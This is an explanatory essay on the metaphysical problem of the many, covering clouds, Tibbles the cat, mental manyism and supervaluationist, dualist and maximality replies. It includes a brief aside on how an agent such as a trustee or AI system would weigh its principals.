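# The problem of the many and the counting of persons and principals

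## What is the problem of the many?

The problem of the many is a puzzle in metaphysics about how many ordinary things there are in a given place. Where there seems to be one cloud, cat or human being, there are many collections of particles that differ from one another by a droplet, a hair or a cell, and each has as good a claim as any other to be the cloud, the cat or the human being. It is hard to explain why only one of them should count, but it is also hard to believe that they all do. Peter Unger's *The problem of the many* (1980) gave the puzzle its name and its best-known form, and the logician P. T. Geach published a closely related puzzle in the same year. Philosophers have since offered at least seven kinds of reply, many of them incompatible, and they disagree even on whether the answer should come from metaphysics, logic or the philosophy of language.

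### The cloud, the cat and the body

Most discussions start with the example of a cloud. In *Many, but almost one* (1999, first published in 1993), David Lewis describes a single cloud in a clear blue sky. From the ground it seems to have a sharp edge, but up close it is a swarm of water droplets that thins out gradually, until we hesitate to say whether an outlying droplet belongs to the cloud or is only near it. No one surface stands out as the edge, and a slightly different boundary would enclose a slightly different collection of droplets that is an equally good candidate for being the cloud. If being such a good candidate is enough to be a cloud, the sky holds a great many clouds. If it isn't, because the candidates rule one another out, the sky holds none. Lewis finds both answers absurd, since there is plainly one cloud.

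Two things overlap when they have a part in common. The fusion of some things is the object made up of just those things, so each of them is a part of it and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. Identity is the relation that a thing has only to itself, so if one fusion contains a droplet that another lacks, they are two objects, however alike they look. Counting by identity means counting any two objects that differ at all as two. A thing has a vague boundary when it has borderline particles, which are neither clearly parts of it nor clearly not. A candidate is a fusion of the thing's clear parts and some of its borderline particles. All the candidates found where we would ordinarily say there is one cloud, cat or person form a cluster.

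Geach's version of the problem concerns Tibbles, a cat with at least 1,000 hairs who sits alone on a mat. It comes from a passage of his *Reference and Generality*, which the blog post *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* (2006) reproduces. The mat holds the whole continuous mass of feline tissue and, for each hair, a slightly smaller mass that includes everything except that hair. If the hair were plucked out, the smaller mass would clearly be a cat. But plucking a hair does not create a cat, so the smaller mass must have been a cat all along, and the mat holds at least 1,001 cats. Geach thought this absurd. He answered that the 1,001 masses are different lumps of tissue but the same cat, and he accepted that no single relation of identity therefore covers both lumps and cats.

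The plucking step is weaker than it looks. Lewis answers that plucking the hair creates no new cat, because the smaller mass, which was only a part of Tibbles, becomes the whole of her. Similarly, if more droplets gather around a cloud, the old fusion of droplets still exists and may be unchanged inside, but it is now only part of a cloud. So whether something is a cloud or a cat can depend on what surrounds it.

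Lewis then repairs the example by supposing that it is spring and Tibbles is shedding. Her hairs loosen gradually until only the hairs around them hold them in place, and at some stage each is neither clearly part of her nor clearly not. If all 1,000 hairs are at that stage, the masses with and without them are equally good candidates for being Tibbles, without any need to imagine plucking the hairs.

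A human body is in the same position. Lewis lists metabolism, perspiration and the shedding of dead skin among the ways an organism's parts come loose. A skin cell on the forearm begins firmly attached, gradually loosens, and ends up resting there like dust, with no obvious moment at which it stops being part of the arm. Nicholas Jones (2010) points out in *Too Many Cats* that closeness alone does not make something part of an animal, since a dust particle on a cat's skin is not part of the cat. Being a part depends on attachment, causal interaction and perhaps more, and these come in degrees. Lewis also thinks that a person has parts spread out in time as well as in space. Since a life begins gradually, whether over weeks or over nanoseconds, it has questionable first stages too, and these are a further source of candidates.

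### How many candidates there are

A cloud with two borderline droplets has four candidates: the core alone, the core with the first droplet, the core with the second, and the core with both. Each further borderline droplet doubles the number, because it can be added to or left out of every existing candidate. So n borderline particles give 2 to the power n candidates, and twenty give 1,048,576. If all 1,000 of Tibbles's hairs are loose, the number of candidates has 302 digits. Geach's 1,001 include only those that lack at most one hair.

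The formula is an idealisation. There is no exact n, because the line between borderline and clear particles is itself blurred. Some small additions also do not produce a candidate. The philosopher Hud Hudson notes that a cloud plus one droplet from a bathtub differs from the cloud by a single droplet but is clearly not a cloud.

Even if candidates with about half of the loose particles are better than the extreme ones, many candidates remain. Of the 1,024 candidates that ten droplets generate, 252 contain exactly five of the ten. Unger's construction avoids this ranking by using candidates with the same number of droplets. Unger's *The Mental Problems of the Many* later restated it with two candidates that differ only in that one has an extra droplet on its far left and the other has an extra droplet on its far right. The two may also have the same mass and volume. Jones counts the possible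 swaps between the millions of droplets on a typical cloud's boundary and the millions just outside it, and gets at least a trillion clouds.

### Eight claims that cannot all be true

The table below lists in plain words the eight claims that make up the puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, along with the family of replies that rejects each one.

| What seems true | Who rejects it |
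|---|---|
| There are several different sets of droplets, and for each it is unclear whether its members form a cloud. | Nobody: this is just the story. |
| There is a cloud in the sky. | Nihilists, who hold that there are no clouds. |
| There is at most one cloud in the sky. | Defenders of overpopulation, who accept the millions. |
| The droplets in each set compose some object. | Brutalists, who hold that only one set composes anything and that nothing explains why. |
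| Different sets of droplets compose different objects. | Geach and other believers in relative identity, for whom different lumps can be the same cloud. |
| If two objects in the sky are both clouds, and are not identical, there are at least two clouds. | Lewis, in one of his two answers: things that share nearly all their parts are almost identical, and we may count them as one. |
| If one of the sets composes a cloud, then any other of them that composes an object composes a cloud. | Supervaluationists and other theorists of vagueness, for whom exactly one candidate is the cloud though nothing settles, or nobody can know, which. |
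| Every cloud is the fusion of some set of droplets. | Those who hold that droplets constitute a cloud without being identical to it. |

There is a cloud, and some set of droplets composes it. Any rival set of droplets also composes something, and that object is different because the sets differ. But if the first object is a cloud, then so is the second, so there are at least two clouds, which contradicts the assumption that the sky holds at most one. Hudson's tentative proposal does not fit the table neatly because he changes the notion of parthood itself, so that a thing has a part only relative to a region of space and time.

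None of these claims is an obvious mistake, and the replies avoid one odd result by accepting another. Some philosophers even defend overpopulation. In *Thinking about Many*, Openshaw accepts that a vast number of near-indiscernible objects almost coincide with any cat or coffee cup, and argues that we can still have thoughts about a particular one of them.

### Why it is not the puzzle of where to draw the line

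Vague words give rise to an older puzzle, the sorites. Jones illustrates it with Bertrand Russell, who was young ten seconds after his birth but not at forty. If he was young at one second, he was surely still young at the next. Each of these statements is compelling, but together they are inconsistent, since enough one-second steps would make him still young at forty. The puzzle arises because a long series runs from a clear case to a clear non-case, with no good place to draw a line.

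The problem of the many doesn't need a series of small changes. As Jones states it, the principle behind Unger's argument is that anything that differs only minutely from a *typical* cloud, in the respects that matter for being a cloud, is a cloud. The principle implies that such a thing is a cloud but not that it is a typical one, so nobody can apply the principle repeatedly until it counts clear sky as a cloud. But there are a million ways to differ minutely from a typical cloud, so someone could draw an exact line between clouds and everything else and still find a million candidates on the cloud side.

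Unger had used sorites reasoning the year before, in *Why There Are No People* (1979). He invented the word "nacknick" for objects of a certain shape, with the rule that a minute difference in shape never affects whether something is a nacknick, and derived the result that some objects both are and are not nacknicks. He has since warned readers not to confuse that reasoning with the problem of the many, in which the leading candidates are all equally good.

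It is harder to say whether vagueness plays any part in the problem. Jones distinguishes two worries that usually go by one name. Unger worries that there are too many candidates. He starts with a cloud whose boundary he takes as settled, finds other objects that are just as cloud-like, and concludes that they are also clouds, distinct from the first. Lewis worries that the candidates are vague. His candidates differ only in their questionable parts, so each has an equal claim to be the original cloud or cat.

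Lewis thinks the problem would disappear in a less gradual world, where hairs came off all at once and no cat had questionable parts. Unger thinks it could survive without vagueness. Even if the facts determined, to the last droplet, which object is our cloud, the droplets would still thin out gradually, and there would still be near-duplicates that look like clouds. Jones argues that without a theory of vagueness, nobody can decide whether Lewis and Unger describe one puzzle or two, and after developing his own theory he sides with Unger. If he is right, a reply that only resolves vagueness may deal with Lewis's candidate cats but not Unger's candidate clouds.

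### Unger's answer: no clouds and no people

Unger originally concluded that there are no clouds. As Jones reconstructs the reasoning, Unger assumed that if clouds exist at all, our ordinary counts of them are mostly right. The argument shows that those counts would be wildly wrong, so nothing satisfies our concept of a cloud. The same goes for tables, cats and human beings. Unger applied the conclusion to himself in a 1979 paper titled "I Do Not Exist".

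Few have followed him. The most obvious reason is that it is harder to believe there are no people than to deny almost any premise that leads to that conclusion, including the premise that only one person is in your chair. This reason would lose its force if every alternative were just as bad. Another problem is that if there are no clouds, the words "that cloud" may refer to nothing. By the same reasoning, we cannot name or point to any human being, so it is unclear what the nihilist is talking about when he describes the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley Rettler argues that for every puzzle nihilism solves, there is a parallel one that it does not solve, such as a sorites about things that have no parts.

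Some nihilists deny only that particles ever compose a larger object, and Jones shows that this does not solve the puzzle. Even if there are no composite objects, we can still say that certain droplets are collectively a cloud. A slightly different lot of droplets is then collectively a cloud too, so we still have many clouds. Unger's nihilism is more thorough, since it denies that the droplets are a cloud in any sense. But anyone who holds it still has to deal with person-like arrangements of particles, and he faces the original question again when he asks how many of them are in the room. Unger himself now says that he blushes to recall those arguments, and treats his own existence as beyond denial.

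Zero is an unworkable number of people for most purposes, but so are the millions. Suppose that Ann has twenty loosening skin cells and Ben has twenty-one. If every candidate is a person and we count by identity, there are 1,048,576 people where Ann is and 2,097,152 where Ben is. If each person gets a vote, Ben outvotes Ann two to one because of a single skin cell. If we add up welfare person by person, the same headache is twice as bad when Ben has it. The problem also affects any agent that has to balance the wishes of its principals, the parties on whose behalf it acts, whether the agent is a trustee with two beneficiaries or an AI system with several users. A trustee who gave equal weight to every person she served would have to count Ben's wishes double, and that weighting would change whenever he or Ann shed a loose cell.

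## Why is the problem harder for persons than for clouds?

Most people can accept a surplus of clouds. If the sky strictly contains a million where we see one, the same amount of rain will fall. Unger thinks we can be almost as relaxed about much of the human body. His 2004 essay *The Mental Problems of the Many* discusses someone who eats a piece of chocolate. Where we see one digestive system, there are billions of overlapping ones that differ by as little as an electron or a hydrogen atom. He thinks it is little more than a choice of words whether we describe what happens as one process of digestion or as billions.

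If each of the billions of overlapping brains supports its own taster, then when someone eats chocolate, billions of people enjoy the same sweetness, and each wrongly believes that nobody else on earth is having exactly that experience. A conversation between two people would likewise have billions of people on each side. Unger finds this absurd. He suspects that tasting differs from digestion because of the privacy of experience. We can attribute digestion to as many overlapping bodies as we like, but a taste seems to belong to one particular subject.

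Mental manyism is the view that each of the many candidates is a conscious subject. Materialists, who in this debate hold that each of us is a material object such as an organism or a brain, have trouble avoiding this view. If you are a material object, you are presumably one of the candidates in your cluster, and the others are so like you that it is hard to see how you could be conscious if they are not.

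### Billions of choosers

Unger thinks that the power to choose makes the problem harder for persons. Suppose he is about to picture a horse, a cat or a dog, has no strong leaning towards any of them, and pictures a cat. If billions of people are in his chair, each has his own power to choose, and if these powers are real, no one's choice settles anyone else's. Billions of independent choices among three animals would split fairly evenly, so it would be an unbelievable coincidence if everyone picked the cat. Unger thinks it extremely unlikely that fewer than ten million would picture a dog. But it is no easier to believe that millions of other people in his chair were picturing a dog while he pictured a cat.

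He then adds a physical signal, this time picturing a dog and writing that down. If millions of the others picked the horse or the cat, why did those who pictured the dog control what appeared on the page? He finds the idea that the largest group wins, as in an election, as absurd as the alternatives.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the candidates choose independently. They share nearly all their neurons. If those neurons do the choosing, the candidates can no more choose differently than they can digest differently, and their agreement is no coincidence. Unger rejects this because he thinks real choice cannot be a by-product of physical processes. So the argument is mainly a problem for people who agree with him about choice but still think we are physical organisms.

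If the candidates cannot choose independently, though, whatever one of them does, billions of others must do as well. Hudson, in *A Materialist Metaphysics of the Human Person* (2001), calls a threat of this kind "many-brothers determinism", and discusses it after considering the reply that there really are many persons. Suppose one candidate decides to raise its arm. The others' arms overlap almost completely with that one, so they go up too. If the others did not decide to raise their arms, they did not act freely. If they all decided at the same moment, none of them could have decided otherwise unless the rest did too.

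A defender of mental manyism can answer that the candidates decide alike because they decide with the same neurons, not because they control one another, and that each of them does what it wants to do. If that is enough for freedom, they can all be free, but it is hard to see how they could be if freedom requires that nothing outside a person constrains his choice.

### Segal's argument, premise by premise

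Unger never set out his premises one by one, but Aaron Segal does in *Materialism and Mental Manyism* (2025). Segal writes the argument in the first person because the word "I" matters to it.

The opening premise, which he calls precise composition, is that if I am material, then some collection of particles composes me. It depends on the idea that a material thing has a definite stock of matter. Philosophers who hold that particles constitute a person without being identical to that person reject this premise. So do those who hold that people are vague objects, which no collection of particles definitely composes.

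The next premise, compositional parity, is that if those particles compose me, then very many other collections also compose objects, each differing from me by at most a few particles. This requires only that one particle more or less cannot determine whether some particles compose anything, not that every collection, however scattered, composes an object. Brutalists reject the premise.

Consciousness parity moves the argument from many objects to many subjects. This premise holds that since I am conscious, all those near-duplicates are conscious too, and that they are distinct from me and from one another. The claim about consciousness rests on the principle that anything that matches a conscious being in every respect that matters to consciousness is itself conscious. Whether a loose cell on my forearm is included surely doesn't matter to consciousness. The claim about distinctness is inferred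 from the near-duplicates having different parts, an inference Hudson rejects using a revised notion of parthood.

The last step towards mental manyism is counting by identity. If the near-duplicates are all conscious and all distinct, then there are very many conscious beings where I am. Lewis would deny this seeming truism if we are counting in the everyday way, by almost-identity. Segal thinks anyone who understands the word "many", in a setting where lives are at stake, can see that the premise is true.

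Together the four premises imply that if I am material, there are very many conscious beings where I am, a view called mental manyism. Segal adds the premise that there are not very many, and concludes that I am not material. He takes this added premise for granted, without defending it at length, because mental manyism would have absurd moral and practical consequences, for instance for decisions about kidney donation. A materialist who is willing to live with those consequences can accept the four premises and reject the added one. But the conditional claim that materialism leads to mental manyism should worry every materialist.

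Segal then applies matching premises to a tree he names Arby, and they imply that if Arby is a tree, there are very many trees where Arby is. If there is only one, then Arby is not a tree. Hardly anyone accepts that, so most philosophers think one of the premises about Arby is false. Segal argues that two of the leading replies, supervaluationism and the appeal to vague objects, are much harder to apply to conscious beings, though we would naturally expect the matching premise about me to be false for the same reason as the one about Arby.

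### What is special about conscious subjects

A tree can be a borderline case. Segal says that some shrub in the early history of trees may have been less of a tree than the one in your front yard. This helps with Arby, because we can hold that each of the overlapping objects is only a borderline tree. But a conscious being, in Segal's sense, is one that there is something it is like to be, and this seems to be all or nothing. A woozy person's experiences are fuzzy, but she definitely has them. Segal thinks that when we say a patient is gradually regaining consciousness, we mean that her experiences are becoming longer and more coherent. If nothing is a borderline case of consciousness, then each candidate is either conscious or not, and since the candidates are alike in everything that matters, either all of them are conscious or none of them is.

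Some physicalists disagree because they hold that facts about consciousness consist entirely in physical facts. Since most physical properties of brains have blurred edges, they expect consciousness to have them too. We cannot easily imagine a half-conscious being, but this might only reflect the limits of our imagination. Brian Cutter's *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* offers a reply that withstands this doubt. It allows that someone might call it indeterminate whether a garden snail has faint experience or none. But your cluster would need a much stranger indeterminacy, in which there is no fact of the matter, for each candidate, as to whether it has vivid, many-coloured experience like yours or no experience at all.

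Consciousness also seems to depend on the subject alone. By contrast, whether something is a cloud depends partly on its surroundings, as Lewis pointed out against Geach. Cutter likewise says that something that could serve as a table isn't one if it is seamlessly embedded in a slightly larger table. Theodore Sider extends this treatment to minds. In his view, to be conscious is to have a certain inner state and not to be a large part of anything else that has that state. Only the largest candidate would then count as conscious.

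Cutter calls this move a "wretched subterfuge". If the largest candidate is in agony, the slightly smaller ones are in exactly the same inner state, and that state is no less bad for them because the word "agony" applies only to something bigger. This is a strong reply, because whatever is bad about agony surely lies in the inner state. The reply also explains why the problem is less troubling for tables, since nothing is better or worse off for being a table.

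The third oddity is the word "I". A name like "Arby" can be vague, with nothing to settle which of the overlapping objects it names. But when I think about myself, the only function of "I" is to pick out the thinker. Segal asks us to imagine that God announces a plan to destroy every particle that does not belong to one particular candidate, Me45. I could sensibly hope that I am Me45 and worry that I'm probably not. If my thought referred indifferently to every candidate in my chair, neither would make much sense.

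Some physicalists accept that "I" is ambiguous in this way. If a thought is just a physical event in a brain, overlapping thinkers share the same thought, and it cannot refer to one of them rather than another. No one could then think about himself alone. Segal answers that perhaps each thinker has his own thought, even where the neurons are shared, or that each uses the shared thought to refer to himself, though he admits that neither option is obviously right. His other example seems stronger to me than the story of Me45, which a defender of ambiguity could dismiss as a natural confusion. Suppose a man with perfectly sharp boundaries is thinking about himself, and God then sprinkles loose atoms around his edges without altering any part of him. On the ambiguity view, the man would lose the ability to think about himself.

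### Why am I not part of a whale?

The number of candidates varies with the size of the body, and David Builes and Caspar Hare, in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?* (2023), argue that this gives us evidence about metaphysics. They start from three assumptions:

- Any material things compose a further thing, so that Barack Obama's sunglasses and the planet Jupiter together make up one object.
- People are material things with finitely many smallest parts.
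- Whether a material thing is conscious depends only on how it actually is in itself. Its surroundings do not matter, and neither does what it would do if things were different.

One object includes all of Obama except a single skin cell. Obama could have existed without that cell and still been conscious, and he would then have been exactly like the slightly smaller object is now. So, by the third assumption, the smaller object is conscious now. The same reasoning works for nearly any small part of him, however firmly attached, so it does not rely on loose or borderline cells.

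As with a cloud's borderline droplets, each additional smallest part roughly doubles the number of parts an object has, so an object with n smallest parts has 2ⁿ − 1 parts, counting itself. Builes and Hare differ in weight by about 20 kilograms. At roughly 10²⁶ atoms per kilogram, the heavier one has about 2 × 10²⁷ more atoms, and so at least 2 to the power of 2 × 10²⁷ times as many parts. Written out, that number would have about 6 × 10²⁶ digits. Most of these parts are not conscious, and nobody knows what fraction are, but Builes and Hare think it safe to say that the ratio between their numbers of conscious parts is also enormous.

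Suppose that you wake up in a prison and know it is either the West Prison or the East Prison. You think it equally likely that the West holds 99 times as many prisoners as the East and that the two hold the same number. If you learn that you are in the West, your confidence that it holds more prisoners should rise to 99/149, or about two thirds. If you learn that you are in the East, that confidence should fall to 1/51, or about 2 per cent, because so few prisoners would be in the East if the West held 99 times as many.

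Suppose the three assumptions together imply that there are M conscious beings near the heavier author for every one near the lighter author, and that both authors start with confidence P in the assumptions. When each learns which body he is in, the heavier author's confidence should become 2PM/(PM + M + 1 − P), and the lighter author's 2P/(P + M + 1 − MP). If P is one half and M is immense, these values are about two thirds and almost zero.

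But both authors are small compared with the heaviest person on Earth. Even if he weighs only one gram more than the runner-up, he has 2 to the power of 10²³ times as many parts, a multiple that is still vast after we divide it by the seven billion people in the authors' estimate. He is small compared with the biggest whale. If the assumptions were true, almost every conscious being on Earth would be part of that whale, and it would be astonishingly unlikely for you to be part of a human being. Since you are, you should be almost certain that at least one assumption is false.

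Even if whales do not wonder which being they are, and we should count ourselves only among beings who do, the heaviest person remains, so nearly everyone would still have strong evidence against the assumptions. Denying that Jupiter and the sunglasses compose anything is not enough either. If near-duplicates of me still exist and are conscious, the number of near-duplicates still depends on how many loose particles a body has, and a whale presumably has many more than I do.

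The more serious doubts concern the two principles of reasoning behind the prison case. The first is that if I know only that I belong to some group, my confidence that I have a feature should match the proportion of the group that has it. The second is that I should update in the usual way when I learn a fact about who I am. Builes and Hare each reject one of them. One rejects the second principle because he thinks that learning who I am should never change my opinions about impersonal matters, such as whether every collection of things composes an object. The other rejects the first because he thinks that all the conscious parts of one body would be aware of exactly the same things, so the question "Which one of them am I?" has no single answer. He would ask only which body's conscious parts have these experiences, and would divide his confidence equally between the two bodies. The argument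 therefore has most force for people who accept both principles, and they must also accept that learning their own weight can give them strong evidence about metaphysics.

### Would souls solve the problem?

Unger thinks the mental problems favour substance dualism, the view that each of us is a non-physical subject who interacts with a body. If dualism is true, the billions of overlapping brains in your head could all support the same soul, and you could have billions of digestive systems and still be one person. He supposes that particles have a propensity that limits how many subjects they can jointly produce, almost always to one.

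Unger supports the idea of a limit by citing patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In his simplified version of the experiments, a patient reaches behind a screen and feels a cube with her right hand and a sphere with her left. She then writes "cube" with her right hand while writing "sphere" with her left. One might conclude that she has two streams of experience, but nobody thinks that she has billions on each side. Unger argues that we have no principled way to stop at two unless nature sets a limit. He admits, though, that he cannot yet believe in substance dualism, partly because he cannot believe that he takes up no space.

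Cutter concludes instead that physicalism is false. Segal argues only against the claim that we are material objects, and a material object could in principle have mental properties that do not reduce to physical ones. Cutter argues that there is only one conscious being in your vicinity, that if physicalism is true at least one candidate is conscious, and that if one is, many are. He defends the last step by distinguishing causing from constituting. A tiny difference can cause a huge one, as when one more straw breaks a camel's back. But the difference between a healthy camel and one with a broken back cannot consist in a microscopic difference, and neither can the difference between agony and no experience at all. A physicalist who says that only one candidate is conscious has to say that the difference between having experience and having none does consist in a microscopic difference.

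If facts about consciousness go beyond the physical facts, this difficulty disappears. Cutter tentatively favours souls, but he thinks his argument supports either souls or organisms with irreducible mental properties. For organisms, he sketches an odd law of nature under which one candidate in each cluster, chosen at random, becomes conscious.

He concedes that neither kind of dualism automatically guarantees a single subject. If billions of brains can each interact with a soul, why doesn't each have its own? Will Bynoe and Nicholas Jones press this point in *Solitude without Souls* (2013). As they reconstruct Unger's view, it needs an extra principle that nearly coincident bodies never support different souls, which doesn't follow from souls being immaterial. Unger also needs special powers that direct each body towards one particular soul, to explain why your body supports you and not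 somebody else. Segal replies to this sort of objection that trouble for souls would not rescue materialism, since both views could be false and we might not exist at all, as Unger once believed.

Bynoe and Jones also offer a materialist alternative with the same structure as Unger's view. They posit a kind of material object, an Experiencer, which is the fusion of all the overlapping human organisms in your chair. Only Experiencers have minds, and a matching principle ensures that nearly coincident organisms are never parts of different Experiencers. You would then be a material object and the only subject in the chair, though not strictly a human organism. They answer the objection that such a small difference in parts could not make such a large mental difference by pointing out that a tiny increase in mass can take a piece of uranium-235 past critical mass.

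Cutter's distinction applies to this example too, because extra mass causes a chain reaction, whereas a physicalist needs the physical difference to constitute the mental one. But Bynoe and Jones are not defending that kind of physicalism. They agree with Unger that if you are the only subject in your chair, the arrangement of your particles cannot explain everything about you. They deny only that this makes you immaterial. They cannot fully explain why there is just one Experiencer. The Experiencer's edge should also be blurred, since it is unclear exactly which particles are borderline parts of a human being, but they set this complication aside as too controversial to settle the matter. Their view therefore depends on a principle they add to get the right number, just as Unger's depends on his limit of one.

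## Can exactly one of the candidates be the person?

Bynoe and Jones get one subject per chair by adding a principle about a special kind of material object. Many philosophers hope to reach the same number without adding anything. They accept that all the candidates exist, but hold that exactly one of them is a person and the others only come very close to being one. It is hard to say which one is the person, because nothing favours any candidate over the others.

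### One person among three candidates

Lewis answers that we don't have to say which one, because words are vague when speakers haven't decided exactly what those words apply to. We decided that "cat" applies to one of the candidates on the mat, but we never decided which. Often this makes no difference, as when you say that a famous architect designed Fred's house. You don't need to have decided whether "house" includes the attached garage, because your statement is true either way.

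Supervaluationism turns this observation into a theory of truth for vague language, using a method that Bas van Fraassen published in 1966. A precisification is one permissible way of making a vague word exact. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every precisification, determinately false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

Suppose that Ann has one loose cell on each arm and, for simplicity, that her cluster has only three candidates. Candidate A includes only the left loose cell, B includes only the right one, and C includes both. On each precisification, "person" applies to just one of the three, and "Ann" refers to that one.

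| Sentence | "Person" applies to A | "Person" applies to B | "Person" applies to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one person here. | true | true | true | determinately true |
| Ann is a person. | true | true | true | determinately true |
| A is a person. | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| Ann includes the left cell. | true | false | true | indeterminate |
| There are three people here. | false | false | false | determinately false |

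So there is determinately one person, though no candidate is determinately that person. If Ben sits down beside Ann, there are two people in the room on every precisification, however many candidates their loose cells give rise to.

Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin use this result to answer Unger's demand for a selection principle. Unger argued that if just one candidate is the cloud, something must select it, and that nothing does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McGee and McLaughlin agree that nothing selects a candidate, which is why none is determinately the cloud. But they hold that there can be exactly one cloud even if nothing selects it.

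It is still peculiar that something in the chair is a person when nothing in the chair is determinately a person. Lewis compares this to my owing you a horse without owing you any particular horse, and thinks we can learn to accept it. Epistemicists avoid this oddity by holding that one candidate is the person but we cannot know which. But they have to believe that our loose use of the word "person" somehow determines which candidate it is, down to the last cell.

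A more serious oddity is that supervaluationists have to say there was determinately a last second of Russell's youth, since there was one on every precisification of "young". They usually explain that this sounds false because we confuse it with the claim that some particular second was determinately the last, which is untrue. J. Robert G. Williams points out that the same confusion should make us doubt that there is determinately a mountain in front of us, since no candidate is determinately a mountain. But nobody doubts it. Williams concludes that there are many mountains, while Jones keeps the single mountain and looks for another explanation of the sorites, the puzzle that made supervaluationism attractive. So a supervaluationist can keep the count of one, but may need a new account of that puzzle.

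### Why only one per cluster?

Not every way of making a vague word exact is permissible. Suppose two piles of sand are borderline heaps of the same shape, one slightly larger than the other. We may count both as heaps, neither, or only the larger, but not only the smaller. Kit Fine called rules of this kind penumbral connections, because they link cases in the penumbra between clear heaps and clear non-heaps.

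The table depends on two such rules. Under the exclusion rule, two candidates that overlap almost entirely can't both be persons. Under the matching rule, "Ann" must refer to whichever candidate "person" applies to. Without the matching rule, candidates could be assigned to "Ann" and "person" in nine ways, and "Ann is a person" would be false on six of them.

The obvious objection is that supervaluationists who adopt the exclusion rule assume what they were supposed to show. Unger argued that if one candidate is a person, the others are too. Supervaluationists reply that only one is, because no permissible precisification makes two of them persons. But someone persuaded by Unger's argument has no reason to accept that restriction.

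One response is that we may start from the claim that there is one person in the chair, because we are more certain of it than of any premise in the argument against it. Rosanna Keefe's work on vagueness suggests a similar response, that theories should explain the fact that there is one person even though it is indeterminate which candidate she is, and that supervaluationism explains it best. Neither response would persuade someone who already doubts that there is only one person.

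A more informative reply is that the exclusion rule is part of what the words mean. Anyone who understands "cloud" knows not to count a second cloud that shares nearly all its droplets with the first. We can't state exactly how much overlap is too much, but the same is true of the rules for most words. This reply seems right for "cloud", "cat" and probably "person", though it justifies the exclusion rule only for words that work this way. It also leaves the matching rule unexplained, because on a widely held view a name simply stands for its bearer, so nothing in the meaning of "Ann" could tie it to "person".

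Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, explains the matching rule with an idea of Lewis's. How we use words doesn't fully settle what they mean. Everything we have ever done with "plus" may fit "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers and 5 for large ones. Lewis thought that "plus" means addition because addition is more natural, meaning that it marks a less gerrymandered division in reality. But the candidates in a cluster are equally natural, so naturalness doesn't settle which one we mean, which makes our words vague. Weatherson proposes that a precisification is an arbitrary way of breaking such ties. If it ranks A as the most natural candidate, then "Ann" refers to A and "person" applies to A for the same reason.

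Since the ranking covers everything that has a meaning, the proposal works for thoughts as well as words. McGee and McLaughlin imagine that Ralph has a belief about Mount Kilimanjaro and that Sparky is an atom near its base. Nothing in Ralph's mind, his neurons or his surroundings makes his belief be about the mountain with Sparky rather than the mountain without it. Weatherson answers that on each precisification one of these is more natural, so Ralph's belief is about whatever "Kilimanjaro" names on that precisification. He accepts that no one object is determinately the subject of the belief. By the same reasoning, when you think about Ann, no candidate is determinately the one you have in mind.

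In *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, McKinnon (2002) argues that supervaluationism doesn't solve the problem, and that the same considerations count against epistemicism. Weatherson reconstructs McKinnon's dilemma with an exhibition of coins. Each coin has its own cluster of candidates, and a precisification picks one from each cluster. If these choices must follow a principle, there are too few precisifications to account for all the vagueness. If they can be arbitrary, then on each precisification one candidate is a coin and a near-duplicate is not, with no principled difference between them.

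Weatherson replies that a coin's intrinsic features don't distinguish it from a subway token anyway. What distinguishes them is the maker's intention, which on each precisification concerns only one candidate. Nobody made Ann with such an intention, so his remark about mountains is more relevant to persons. Where it is indeterminate whether two peaks are one mountain or two, he thinks we must accept that one thing can be a mountain and another not, without any deep reason for the difference. This is easy to accept about mountains but much harder to accept about persons, if "person" means a being with experiences.

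Jones has a more basic complaint, which is that Lewis's method stops us from expressing the puzzle instead of solving it. The puzzle was that the candidates have an equal claim to be cats. But on every precisification exactly one of them is a cat, so it is determinately false that their claims are equal. Lewis had considered a version of this objection, prompted by remarks of Saul Kripke's. He replied that we drop the supervaluationist rule whenever it would make nonsense of what someone is trying to say. Then we may say that the candidates have an equal claim, and even that they are all cats. He sees no harm in this as long as there is also a good and natural sense in which there is only one. But then the answer to "How many?" depends on whether the rule is in force, so anyone who needs a single number has to decide that first.

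### Large parts of a person

Another argument for one person per cluster appeals to what things are attached to. In *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (2003), Sider calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has the property don't have it. All of a house except one window would have been a house if the window had never existed. The only reason it isn't a second house is that it is a large part of a house. Sider thinks we use "house", "cat" and "rock" this way because it keeps our counts manageable and lets us refer to one thing at a time.

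Maximality gives a reason for the exclusion rule, but it doesn't settle where the person's boundary is. If the person is the largest candidate, we still have to know which particles are close enough to being parts of her to be included in a candidate, and that is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point against Thomas Sattig's proposal that a mountain is the maximal fusion of all the mountain candidates. Maximality also doesn't settle the choice between two candidates when neither is part of the other, as with A and B, unless a larger candidate contains both. It therefore has to be combined with a theory of vagueness.

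Sider and Trenton Merricks disagree about whether consciousness is maximal. *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience* (Merricks 1998) attacks the view that what a whole is like in itself depends entirely on what its atoms are like and how they are arranged. Suppose that a woman loses one atom from her left index finger and is otherwise unchanged. The remaining atoms then compose a conscious being. If the features and arrangement of atoms alone determine whether they compose a conscious being, the same atoms must already have composed one before the loss. That being was not the woman, because she still had the extra atom, so there were two conscious beings where she was, and by similar reasoning a great many. Merricks is certain that there was only one. He concludes that the features and arrangement of a thing's atoms don't determine whether it is conscious.

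Sider replies that only the largest candidate counts as conscious. He imagines a woman, Martha, and calls everything in her except her right index finger Martha-minus. Martha-minus contains Martha's brain and "speaks" whenever Martha speaks, so it passes our usual tests for consciousness, and we must have some other reason for not counting it as conscious. Sider concludes that we exclude it because the concept of consciousness is maximal. To support this, he imagines a world that contains only an exact duplicate of Martha-minus. The duplicate would surely be conscious, so whatever keeps Martha-minus from being conscious must lie outside it.

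But Sider grants that a single atom can't make the difference between having his full range of experiences and having none, like a doorknob. He therefore says that Martha-minus is conscious*, meaning that she has everything consciousness requires internally and fails to be conscious only because she is part of something larger. In his view, the many conscious* things sitting in a chair don't crowd each other out, because they share a brain and think the same thoughts.

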